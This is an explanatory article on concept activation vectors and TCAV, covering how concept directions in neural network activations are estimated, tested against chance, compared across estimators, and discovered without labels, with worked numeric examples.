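# Concept activation vectors: how directions inside a neural network are found, named and tested

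## What a concept activation vector is and how TCAV uses it

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's internal activations that stands for a concept a person can name, such as "striped". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term and a procedure called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). TCAV counts how often a small step along a CAV raises a classifier's score for a chosen class. An analyst can use TCAV to ask whether an image classifier relies on stripes when it labels a picture "zebra".

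The older tools for such questions were mostly saliency maps, which shade the pixels that most affect the prediction for one picture. A bright patch on a zebra's flank doesn't show whether the stripes, the colour or the outline of the animal mattered, and each picture needs a separate map. Kim and colleagues wanted a single number relating a concept to a whole class. They also wanted people with little machine-learning expertise to be able to take a trained network and, without retraining it, test any concept they could illustrate with examples.

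### Layers, activations and gradients

A neural network is a sequence of layers that do simple arithmetic. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is the activation at that layer. An activation of 1,000 numbers is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a direction in that space specifies how to change all 1,000 numbers at once in fixed proportions. Near the end, an image classifier produces one number per class, called the logit. It then converts the logits into probabilities and predicts the class with the highest logit.

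A linear classifier sorts points into two groups using a weighted sum. It multiplies each entry of the activation a by a weight, adds the results to get the dot product w · a, then adds a constant b and checks whether the total is above zero. The points where w · a + b is exactly zero form a flat boundary. The weight vector w is perpendicular to this boundary and is called its normal.

The gradient of a logit with respect to an activation has one entry for each number in the activation, giving the rate at which the logit rises as that number alone increases. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase. Its dot product with any direction of length 1 is the directional derivative, the rate at which the logit changes along that direction.

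### Why a concept might be a direction

Several older findings led to the idea that networks often store a concept such as "striped" as a direction, though nothing in their training requires them to.

One came from language, where Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied the vectors that a network learned for individual words as it was trained to predict the next word of news text. Pairs of words in the same relation differed by roughly the same offset, so apple minus apples was close to car minus cars. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", they computed b − a + c and looked for the word whose vector lay at the smallest angle to the result. King minus man plus woman was very close to queen. On 8,000 grammatical questions such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", their best vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the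 time, while guessing would be right a small fraction of one per cent of the time. The regularity is real but inconsistent. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that a later set of word vectors, GloVe, reached 75% on one analogy test but fell below 30% on a larger one.

CAVs build on the linear probes that Alain and Bengio (2016) used to study the inner layers of image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a label from the activations of one layer, while the network stays unchanged. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the error of probes predicting the picture's class fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they measured. Later layers cannot hold more information about the picture than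 the pixels do, so the error falls because those layers arrange the information in a way that a linear classifier can use more easily. The paper also found that the layers of a small network for handwritten digits reduced probe error from 8% to 2% before any training, when the weights were still random, so a probe can succeed without detecting anything the network has learned.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) studied single units instead of directions. They compared the image regions where each unit responded most strongly with pixel-by-pixel labels for objects, parts, textures and colours, and counted the concepts that had at least one matching unit. They then randomly rotated the activation space of one layer, which mixes all 256 units but preserves everything a later layer could extract, and the count fell by 80%. Concepts had therefore lined up with individual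 units far more than with arbitrary mixtures of them, and most random directions have no obvious name. A linear classifier can weight the units in any combination, so the rotation doesn't affect it. Given examples of a concept, it can find the concept whether it sits on one unit or is spread across many.

The general assumption behind CAVs is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) state roughly that a direction in activation space can represent a concept, that the projection of an activation onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and that adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept and treats an activation as approximately a weighted sum of concept directions, while the weak form covers only some concepts.

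The strong form is false as a universal law. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. No counterexample can refute the weak form, because it only makes a claim about "some" concepts. Test results also depend heavily on how the analyst describes the concept. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on records of the board game Othello, in which linear probes distinguished "my piece" from "your piece" with 99% accuracy but "black piece" from "white piece" with only 62–75%. The lower result had at first looked like evidence of a non-linear representation. They conclude that a claim of linearity can only be tested for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of different claims, and Barez and colleagues call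 it a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) distinguishes three senses of "linear": a simple classifier can read the concept off the activation, moving along a direction steers the output, and activations are sums of such directions. TCAV uses the first sense to find its vector and something close to the second to interpret the result. It does not need the third, which later tools such as sparse autoencoders (small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions) depend on.

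### The procedure, step by step

The analyst first chooses a concept set, such as photographs of striped things, and a comparison set, usually random photographs. The concept does not have to be one of the network's classes. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.

Next the analyst picks a layer, runs both sets through the network up to that point and records the activations. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports that the original software uses a linear support vector machine by default, but other linear classifiers also work. The classifier rarely separates the groups perfectly, and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) gives typical accuracies of 80–95%.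 The CAV, written v, is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept examples.

The concept examples have now done their work, and the analyst turns to ordinary inputs of the class under study, here pictures of zebras. Write f(x) for the activation that input x produces at the chosen layer, and hₖ for the function that the remaining layers compute from an activation to the logit of class k. The conceptual sensitivity of class k to the concept, at input x, is the directional derivative

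S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [hₖ(f(x) + εv) − hₖ(f(x))] / ε = ∇hₖ(f(x)) · v

where ∇hₖ is the gradient. As Li, in *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on the method, points out, the sign depends only on the angle between the gradient and the CAV. Below 90 degrees, a small step along v raises the zebra logit; above 90 degrees, it lowers it. The quantity concerns a change from where the activation already is. It does not measure how much the stripes already in the picture contributed to the logit.

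Finally, the TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs with positive sensitivity. With Xₖ for the set of inputs of class k,

TCAV score = (number of x in Xₖ with S(x) > 0) / (number of x in Xₖ)

A score of 0.8 for "striped" and "zebra" means that a small step along the striped direction would raise the zebra logit for 80% of the zebra pictures. Researchers usually interpret scores near 1 as a mostly positive influence, scores near 0 as a mostly negative one, and scores near 0.5 as no consistent effect.

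### What the count of signs discards

A toy example with a two-dimensional activation and four inputs shows the arithmetic. Let the CAV be v = (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1 because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.

| Gradient at the input | Dot product with v | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 | 0.8 | yes |
| (0, −1) | 0 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 | −0.6 | no |
| (0.5, −1) | 0.5 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 | −0.2 | no |
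| (−0.2, 1) | −0.2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 | 0.44 | yes |

Two of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5. The mean of all four is 0.44 / 4 = 0.11. People usually read a score of 0.5 as "no consistent effect", which is reasonable here for direction, but the score doesn't show that one input has a large positive sensitivity and another has a negative one nearly as large. Multiplying the first gradient by ten raises its sensitivity to 8 and the mean to 1.91, but leaves the score at 0.5.

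The score can also change a lot after a small change in the CAV. Turning the CAV by about 11 degrees, to (0.9, 0.436), raises the third sensitivity from −0.2 to 0.014 and changes no other sign. The score rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because the third input now counts as much as any other positive one, even though the concept has almost no effect on it.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, trace much of the method's instability to this jump at zero. They propose scoring each input on a smooth scale instead of as yes or no, so that a sensitivity close to zero counts as about one half. They also point out that, because only positive sensitivities count, a class whose logit does not change along the direction scores 0, the same as a class whose logit falls along it for every input. Kim and colleagues noted that a measure could take magnitude into account. The sign count is easy to explain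 and prevents a few inputs with huge gradients from dominating the result, but anyone who wants to know how much a concept matters also needs the sensitivities.

### Relative CAVs

Related concepts tend to have similar directions. The CAVs for brown hair and black hair, for example, are far from perpendicular, and a network's sensitivity to one partly carries over to the other. To handle this, Kim and colleagues defined the relative CAV, which replaces the random comparison set with examples of another concept. The classifier learns to separate activations of concept C from activations of concept D, and the normal to its decision boundary points towards C and away from D. The analyst can also pool several comparison concepts, such as dots and meshes when testing for stripes. Many of the experiments in the original paper, including the zebra one, use relative CAVs.

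When the comparison set consists of dotted and meshed pictures, the direction largely excludes what they share with striped pictures, such as being close-ups of a repeating texture. A high score then supports a claim about stripes relative to dots and meshes. The score could be high because stripes raise the zebra logit, or because dots lower it and the step along the direction moves away from them.

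### Testing against chance

A linear classifier will return a normal for any two sets of pictures, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with the same concept set and a fresh random comparison set each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5 by more than the scatter of the scores would explain. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They have two, so a threshold of 0.05 would become 0.025. In the zebra experiment, "dotted" scored high in one layer of GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier, but those scores failed the test.

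Swapping the two sets of examples used to train a random CAV reverses its direction, and so the sign of every sensitivity. Unless some sensitivities are exactly zero, the scores before and after the swap add up to 1, so the average over many random CAVs is 0.5. A single random CAV can still score anywhere from 0 to 1. In many classifiers, each logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so its gradient at that layer is the same for every input. All the sensitivities are then equal, and the score has to be 0 or 1 whatever the CAV's direction. A score of 1 from one run is therefore weak evidence that the concept matters to the classifier.

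Later work compares TCAV scores with a measured chance level instead of the theoretical one. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept and more from pairs of random sets, then compare the two groups using Welch's t-test, which allows them to differ in spread, with a threshold of 0.01. Their measured baseline is often very close to 0.5. Li recommends at least ten random sets and describes a run of the public software with ten random sets and 50 pictures per set, in which "striped" and "zigzagged" passed for the zebra class and "dotted" failed.

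A concept can pass the test even when its effect is close to zero. Suppose 500 scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is 0.1 / √500, or about 0.0045, so the mean is more than four standard errors from 0.5 and passes. The average also hides how much single runs can differ. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a practitioner may get 0.7 on one run and 0.5 on the next. And because every retraining reuses the same concept set, any flaw in that set affects all 500 scores. If all the striped photographs show fabric, the direction that passes the test will be one for striped fabric.

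### Decodability, dependence and the label

TCAV bundles together three questions that can have different answers.

The linear classifier's accuracy on examples it has not seen shows whether the concept is decodable from the activations. Kim and colleagues found that colours were decodable throughout the network, while objects and people became more decodable in later layers. Decodability alone does not show that the concept affects the output, as the untrained digit network demonstrates. Lee and colleagues also distinguish between forming a representation and using it.

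The sensitivity scores are meant to test whether the output depends on the direction. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes CAV methods as an attempt to close the gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses. Kim and colleagues found some support for this approach in networks trained on captioned pictures, where they could estimate which cue each network relied on, and in a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Schnoor and colleagues take the scores to address whether the model uses a concept for its prediction, but Barez and colleagues hold that CAVs, like probes, in general provide no causal evidence about a concept's role.

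Much of that disagreement goes away once the vector is distinguished from the concept. The gradient describes how the later layers respond to a change in the activation. If the activation moved slightly along v, the logit would change at the rate S. This is a causal claim, but only about a tiny step along v. It applies to stripes only if such a step amounts to adding stripes and nothing else, which no gradient can establish.

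A CAV may not represent exactly the concept it is named after. Nicolson and colleagues point out that naming a CAV after its concept set assumes that the name describes the vector completely and accurately. A CAV labelled "striped" may also respond to red, which they call entanglement, and its TCAV score will then include the effect of red without any sign that it does. *ICON decomposition* raises the same problem for correlated concepts in general. There was an early hint of this in the original paper, where Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on pictures of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes. The direction had picked up something about business clothing, so a classifier's sensitivity to "CEO", measured along that direction, could just as well be sensitivity to suits.

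## Computing a direction from labelled examples

The same pictures and layer can yield different CAVs, depending on the formula the analyst uses to turn the two sets of activations into one vector. The original procedure takes the normal to a linear classifier's boundary. A simpler formula subtracts the average activation of the comparison set from that of the concept set. The two vectors can differ enough to reverse a conclusion about whether a model relies on a concept.

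### Classifier directions

Write aᵢ for the activation of example i, and tᵢ for its label: +1 if the example shows the concept, −1 if it belongs to the comparison set. Many choices of the weight vector w and the constant b separate the two sets about equally well. Each type of classifier settles the matter by minimising its own cost, averaged over the examples:

| Classifier | Cost of one example |
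|---|---|
| Support vector machine | max(0, 1 − tᵢ(w · aᵢ + b)) |
| Logistic regression | log(1 + exp(−tᵢ(w · aᵢ + b))) |
| Ridge regression | (tᵢ − w · aᵢ − b)² |

Support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge regression usually add a penalty such as λ‖w‖² to discourage large weights, with λ set by the analyst. In a support vector machine, an example far enough on the correct side of the boundary adds nothing to the loss, so only examples near the boundary or on the wrong side determine w. In logistic regression, every example affects w, though those already classified correctly with confidence have very little effect. Ridge regression treats the labels as the numbers +1 and −1 and counts any deviation from them as error. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Navigating Neural Space* that the resulting direction also depends on λ and on the random seed, especially when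 examples are few.

The weight vector of a linear probe and a classifier CAV are the same object. Alain and Bengio were interested in the accuracy of their probes, and the weights were a by-product. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) describes obtaining a CAV by training a probe and extracting its weights. Two weight vectors with the same accuracy are interchangeable as probes but may give different results as CAVs, since a gradient can have a positive dot product with one and a negative dot product with the other. When a layer outputs hundreds of thousands of numbers and the analyst has 120 pictures, infinitely many weight vectors will usually separate those pictures perfectly.

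### Mean differences

Let m₊ be the average activation of the concept set and m₋ that of the comparison set. The mean-difference direction is

d = m₊ − m₋

Ridge regression predicts the label from the activation. Pahde and colleagues instead derive the direction by predicting each entry of the activation from the label, coded as 0 or 1. The least-squares slope for each entry is its average over the examples labelled 1 minus its average over those labelled 0. This formula has no penalty to set and uses no random seed.

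Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, propose a close relative. Their vector points from the average m of all the activations, concept and comparison together, to the average of the concept set:

v ∝ m₊ − m

FastCAV uses the direction m₊ − m, where m₊ is the mean activation of the n₊ concept examples and m is the mean over all examples. If the n₋ comparison examples have mean m₋, then m = (n₊m₊ + n₋m₋) / (n₊ + n₋), so m₊ − m = n₋ / (n₊ + n₋) × (m₊ − m₋). The FastCAV vector is therefore a positive multiple of the mean difference, m₊ − m₋, and the two are always identical once scaled to length 1.

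FastCAV's practical advantage is speed. Schmalwasser and colleagues computed CAVs for eight image classifiers, using 60 pictures per concept and 60 random ones, and found FastCAV 46 times faster on average than a support vector machine. For one large model, whose layers averaged about 900,000 numbers, computing a CAV took 6 seconds with FastCAV and 302 with the support vector machine. The support vector machine did not finish within the time limit on one of the eight models. On the other seven, the two methods' accuracies at telling concept pictures from random ones differed by at most three percentage points.

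The directions had average cosine similarities (the dot product of two vectors of length 1) between 0.81 and 0.90. Schmalwasser and colleagues call this high, and it is high in a space with so many dimensions, where two random directions would be almost perpendicular. But these similarities correspond to angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees, so a gradient can still have components with opposite signs along the two directions. Using a new set of random pictures changed the support vector machine's direction even more. Its average similarity from one random set to the next was only 0.22 to 0.45, compared with 0.60 to 0.83 for FastCAV.

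Many of the vectors used to steer language models are also mean differences. To steer a model, an engineer adds a vector v to its activations as it runs, changing an activation a to a + αv, where α sets the strength and sign. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the steering library EasySteer, give honesty, refusal and sentiment as examples of concepts that v can represent. One common method, contrastive activation addition, takes pairs of prompts that differ in whether they show some behaviour and averages the difference in activation over the pairs. Because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, this gives m₊ − m₋ for two matched sets.

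### Why a classifier direction can point away from the concept

A classifier picks up the concept and also cancels whatever else interferes with separating the two sets. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) described the consequences for brain research, where researchers commonly trained a classifier on recordings from many sensors and took large weights as a sign of which brain regions were involved.

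Suppose one sensor records the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). The two weights are equal in size, even though the second sensor doesn't record the signal at all. Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract the signal a filter, and the vector that shows where the signal appears a pattern. Here the pattern is (1, 0). A surgeon who mistook the filter for the pattern when deciding where to cut could seriously harm the patient.

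The same thing can happen inside a network. Take a layer with two numbers, a₁ and a₂. Striped pictures have an average activation that is (1, 0) higher than that of comparison pictures, so stripes raise a₁ by 1 and leave a₂ alone. Both numbers also vary from picture to picture for some unrelated reason, such as the picture's overall contrast, and they tend to rise and fall together. Within each set, a₁ and a₂ have variance 1 and covariance 0.8, which gives the covariance matrix

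C = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

For a classifier with weights w = (1, c), the average of w · a is 1 higher for striped pictures whatever c is, because a₂ has the same average in both sets. Changing c only changes the variance of w · a within each set, which is 1 + 1.6c + c². The two sets overlap least when this variance is smallest, which happens at c = −0.8, where it is 0.36, compared with 1 at c = 0.

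The optimal linear classifier's weight vector is therefore proportional to (1, −0.8), which is arctan 0.8, or about 39 degrees, from (1, 0). The weight on a₂ subtracts the contrast that a₁ and a₂ share and does not represent stripes.

Suppose the gradient of the model's logit is (0, 1), so the logit depends only on a₂. Stripes do not change a₂, so they have no influence on the logit. The classifier direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.78, −0.62). It gives a sensitivity of (0, 1) · (0.78, −0.62) = −0.62, and an analyst would conclude that stripes lower the logit. The mean difference gives the correct sensitivity, (0, 1) · (1, 0) = 0.

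If every input has this gradient, the TCAV score is 0 both when the logit falls along a direction and when it does not change, so the score does not show the contrast. With real samples, the estimated mean difference would tilt slightly to one side or the other, and its score would switch between 0 and 1 from run to run.

For two groups with normal distributions and the same covariance matrix C, the optimal direction in any number of dimensions is

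w ∝ C⁻¹(m₊ − m₋)

which statisticians know as Fisher's linear discriminant. It coincides with the mean difference if C is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that all the numbers vary equally and independently of one another. Schmalwasser and colleagues rely on this assumption when they argue that FastCAV and the support vector machine should agree, and they concede that it is a strong one. In the two-number example a covariance of 0.2 instead of 0.8 would shrink the error from 39 degrees to 11, so the damage depends on how strongly the unrelated variation links the numbers. Other classifiers have the same tendency. Pahde and colleagues prove that if two weight vectors produce the same averages but different amounts of spread, the expected objectives of logistic regression and of support vector machines both favour the one with less spread.

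Changing the scale of an activation can also distort the classifier direction. If a₁ were ten times larger throughout, the mean difference would be (10, 0), which still points along a₁, but the classifier direction would be proportional to (0.1, −0.8), about 83 degrees away. The classifier gives a larger input a smaller weight, so scaling up an activation turns the classifier direction away from it. Pahde and colleagues prove this for logistic regression without a penalty. Rescaling all activations to the same spread before training helps, but they observe that people who compute CAVs commonly skip this step.

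Haufe and colleagues show that an analyst can convert a filter w into the corresponding pattern by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of all the activations. In the example, pooling two sets of equal size adds 0.25 to the variance of a₁, because the sets have different averages. Multiplying the pooled covariance matrix [[1.25, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] by w = (1, −0.8) gives (0.61, 0), which again points along a₁.

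Pahde and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real network, the image classifier VGG16. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions and brightened X-rays of children's hands, then ran each picture through the network with and without the edit and recorded how the activation changed. At every convolutional layer, the mean difference was closer to this change than the support vector machine's direction was. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the mean difference, because the reference is also a difference between activations with and without the concept. However, a CAV is supposed to represent this change when an analyst asks what adding the concept would do. The mean difference also did better in a test with synthetic pictures of birds, in which the experimenters chose which body part defined each class.

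### What the mean difference absorbs

The mean difference includes everything that differs on average between the two sets. Suppose 90% of the striped photographs show outdoor scenes but only 40% of the comparison photographs do, and the two features add up in the activation. The mean difference is then the stripes direction plus 0.5 times the outdoors direction. A model that responds to outdoor scenes will appear to respond to stripes. Collecting more photographs of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the outdoors term.

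A classifier can handle this confound better. If some photographs in each set are outdoor scenes and some are not, the outdoors direction is less useful for telling the sets apart, so the classifier gives it less weight. The same cancelling that produced the wrong answer about a₂ removes part of a real confound here. Neither method can help if every striped photograph was shot outdoors and every comparison photograph indoors.

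Matching the two sets of examples more closely improves the mean difference. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) argue that CAVs built from whole pictures pick up the background. They use a segmentation model to cut out the region that shows the concept, such as a yellow beak, and compute the mean difference between those regions and regions that show other concepts. Paired prompts serve the same purpose for language models, because subtracting one prompt's activation from the other's removes most of what the two prompts have in common.

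The mean difference can also be worse than a classifier at detecting the concept. In the two-number example, if the activations are normally distributed and the two sets are equally large, a threshold along the classifier direction sorts 80% of pictures correctly, while the best threshold along the mean difference sorts 69% correctly. Pahde and colleagues found the same trade-off in VGG16, where the support vector machine separated the sets better but its direction was further from the concept's.

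Schmalwasser and colleagues found no such loss of accuracy. FastCAV was slightly more accurate in six of the seven models they could compare, probably because their samples were small. A classifier's advantage comes from learning how the entries in an activation vary together, and it can learn very little about that from 120 pictures when the activation has hundreds of thousands of entries. FastCAV also beat the full Fisher discriminant, which has to estimate the whole covariance matrix.

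The right estimator depends on the purpose. Haufe and colleagues contrast the surgeon with the designer of a brain–computer interface for paralysed patients, who needs accurate predictions but does not need to interpret the weights. Someone who wants to flag every picture containing stripes is like the designer, and should use the direction that is most accurate on new pictures. Someone who wants to know whether stripes influence the zebra logit is closer to the surgeon, and has better reason to trust a mean difference between well-matched sets. If the two directions give sensitivities with opposite signs, that is a reason to examine the comparison set before trusting either result.

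### Concepts measured on a scale

Some concepts come in amounts. Pathologists who grade breast cancer consider how large and irregular the cell nuclei are, and dividing nuclei into "large" and "not large" would throw away most of the measurement. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replaced the classifier with a regression. If cᵢ is the measured amount of the concept in picture i, the regression concept vector is the v that minimises

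Σᵢ (cᵢ − v · aᵢ)²

Sensitivity is again the dot product of the gradient with v, and it now describes how the output responds to a step towards higher values of the measure. To summarise many inputs, Graziani and colleagues proposed a score that keeps the magnitudes TCAV discards:

Br = R² × (mean sensitivity / standard deviation of the sensitivities)

R² is the share of the variation in c that the regression explains. A concept scores close to zero if the layer barely encodes it or if the concept's effect varies widely from picture to picture. Dividing all the scores by the largest absolute value then scales them to between −1 and 1. The score is undefined if the sensitivities are all identical, as they are for a logit at the last hidden layer of many classifiers, because computing it involves dividing by their standard deviation, which is then zero.

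They tried this on a network that detects tumour tissue in images of lymph nodes, using measurements from 300 image patches where the outlines of the nuclei were known. Higher contrast inside the nuclei pushed the output towards "tumour", with a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25. Texture correlation, a measure of how well pixels predict their neighbours, pushed it strongly the other way, with scores of 0.1 and −1. The Euler number, which counts holes in a shape, served as a negative case because its regression was so unstable that v may have been a random direction. A t-test on its TCAV scores gave a p-value of 0.01, at the threshold for significance, whereas the test on Br gave 1.0.

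A regression concept vector predicts the concept from the activation, so it is a filter and, like a classifier direction, can point in a different direction from the concept. The corresponding pattern consists of the covariance between each entry of the activation and the measurement c. For a concept that is either present or absent, this reduces to the mean difference.

### Concepts that no single direction captures

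Every estimator so far assumes that one direction can represent the concept, but Crabbé and van der Schaar describe a case where none can represent stripes. A classifier distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows, and its last hidden layer keeps the four animals in separate clusters. Suppose the clusters are at the corners of a square, with tigers at (0, 0), zebras at (1, 1), lions at (1, 0) and cows at (0, 1). The classifier can tell the animals apart because a straight line can separate each one from the other three. But the striped animals are at opposite corners, so no straight line can separate them from the plain ones. The striped and plain animals also have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), so the mean difference is zero and gives no direction.

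Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They start from a kernel κ(a, a′), a function that is large when two activations are close together and small when they are far apart. The concept density at a point a is its average closeness to the concept examples minus its average closeness to the comparison examples:

ρ(a) = average of κ(a, a₊) − average of κ(a, a₋)

With κ(a, a′) = exp(−‖a − a′‖²) and one example per animal, the tiger's corner has an average closeness of (1 + e⁻²) / 2 ≈ 0.57 to the striped animals and e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 to the plain ones, so its density is about 0.2. The zebra's corner has the same density, and the lion's and cow's corners have −0.2. The points with positive density make up the concept activation region. Computing a point's density requires comparing it with every stored example, so for large sets Crabbé and van der Schaar instead train a support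 vector machine with the same kernel. The trained machine keeps only some of the examples, and its boundary can be curved.

A region has no single direction along which to take a derivative, so Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the TCAV score with the TCAR score, the share of a class's inputs whose activations fall inside the region. A TCAR score of 1 for zebras and stripes means that the activations of every zebra picture fall inside the stripes region, which would be true even if the later layers made no use of stripes. Crabbé and van der Schaar report that TCAR scores match human annotations of the concepts better than TCAV scores do. This is good evidence that the region captures where the concept is present, but weak evidence about whether the model uses it.

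Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, keep the derivative and let the direction change from input to input. They train a second model g that predicts the amount of the concept from the activation and may be non-linear. At a given activation, the shortest step that raises g by one unit, to a first approximation, is ∇g / ‖∇g‖². The concept gradient is the change in the logit that this step would produce:

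CG = (∇hₖ · ∇g) / ‖∇g‖²

If g is linear, ∇g is its weight vector at every input, and the concept gradient has the same sign as the ordinary conceptual sensitivity. The two differ only in size, because TCAV divides by the length of the vector once and the concept gradient divides by it twice. Bai and colleagues construct a small network whose output is 0.1 times one concept plus 1 times another, but an inner layer stores the weaker concept on a scale a hundred times smaller. Dividing once makes the weaker concept look ten times as influential as the stronger one, while dividing twice recovers the true weights, 0.1 and 1. On trained networks, they found almost no difference between the two methods.

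The method takes more work than computing a CAV. The analyst needs enough labelled examples to fine-tune a copy of the network on the concept, and has to search for the right layer by unfreezing one more layer at a time, starting from the output, until the concept predictions stop improving. Many changes to an activation would raise the concept by one unit, and some of them would also alter other things. Bai and colleagues choose the smallest change, "the shortest step", on the grounds that it changes nothing unnecessary.

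The clearest evidence for the concept gradient comes from an artificial task in which the concepts were sine waves of the inputs and each concept's true influence was known. The concept gradient's squared error was about a tenth of the best CAV's. A second test used bird photographs with 112 labelled attributes. The attributes were ranked for each picture by estimated importance, and the score was the share of the bird's actual attributes that appeared in the top 30. For three networks, this share was about 98% with the concept gradient and between 61% and 73% with TCAV. The paper's introduction gives a much smaller gap of 6% between the best results of each. A method can score well on this measure by ranking the attributes a bird has near the top, whether or not the network used them to identify it.

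A non-linear concept model still has the problem that Haufe and colleagues described. In the example with a₁ and a₂, the best linear concept model is still proportional to (1, −0.8). If g has exactly these weights, the concept gradient for the logit that responds only to a₂ is −0.8 / 1.64, or about −0.49, when it should be zero. A more flexible g may predict the concept more accurately, but its gradient will still contain whatever g uses to cancel unrelated variation.

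## Finding concept directions without labels

A method that needs labels can only test concepts the analyst has already thought of. If a classifier recognises basketball by the players' jerseys and nobody collects pictures of jerseys, no CAV will reveal this. Other methods look for recurring patterns in the activations, which the analyst names afterwards. The first of these methods automated the choice of a concept set, and later ones learn tens of thousands of directions at once.

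### Clustering pieces of pictures

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced ACE, which builds concept sets from images of a single class. ACE divides each of 50 photographs into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that small segments show colours and textures while large ones show parts or whole objects. It scales each segment to the network's input size and records its activation at a late layer. K-means clustering sorts these activations into 25 groups, placing each one in the group whose average is nearest. ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to each average and drops groups that come from only a few photographs. Each remaining group serves as a concept set for TCAV.

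For the class "basketball", the group showing jerseys had the highest TCAV score, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 basketball training photographs they checked. An analyst who had tested only "ball" and "hoop" would have missed the link to jerseys.

People find the groups coherent. When 30 participants were shown six segments, one of which did not belong, they identified it 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts labelled by hand. They agreed less about names. When they described a group in one word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym of it.

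ACE can split one concept into several. It returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as separate groups with similarly high scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network represents them differently. It also puts each segment in exactly one group, so a segment that shows both a wheel and a police logo has to count as one or the other.

### From clusters to sums of directions

Matrix factorisation removes that restriction by describing an activation as a sum of several directions. Suppose a layer has two numbers, one for mouths and one for eyes, and three pictures have activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). K-means needs a third group for the picture with both. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation around the average. Here it returns first (1, −1), or "mouth rather than eyes", and then (1, 1), or "mouth plus eyes". Non-negative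 matrix factorisation allows only addition, so it returns (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, applied this to image classifiers in a method called ICE. An image classifier's layer often outputs a grid, with one list of numbers for each position in the picture. ICE stacks the lists from all positions in all pictures of a class as the rows of a matrix A, and finds two smaller matrices that minimise

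‖A − UV‖², with no negative entries in U or V

The rows of V are the concept directions. Each row of U gives the amount of each direction at one position, so U shows where in the picture a concept appears. The method requires activations without negative entries, which most image classifiers provide because they apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The method is called "invertible" because multiplying U by V gives approximate activations that the network's later layers can process.

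Zhang and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the directions. Participants saw a picture with one region highlighted and chose which of five sets of examples showed the same concept, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Across three combinations of network and dataset, they were right 63–81% of the time with non-negative factorisation, 45–79% with clustering and 38–57% with PCA. Factorisation's advantage over PCA was statistically significant in all three cases, but its advantage over clustering was significant in only one. PCA reproduced the network's predictions best, which suggests that directions can summarise the activations efficiently and still be hard for people to recognise.

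Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) developed CRAFT, which factorises the activations of crops from pictures that the model assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong. In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two concepts that most influenced this label were dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and what looked like ski trousers, which people often wear to clear snow.

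CRAFT can also break up a concept that the analyst can't interpret. Late layers tend to merge the activations of pictures from the same class, so separate concepts can end up sharing one direction. To separate them, the analyst takes the 10% of crops with the largest amount of the confusing concept and factorises their activations at an earlier layer.

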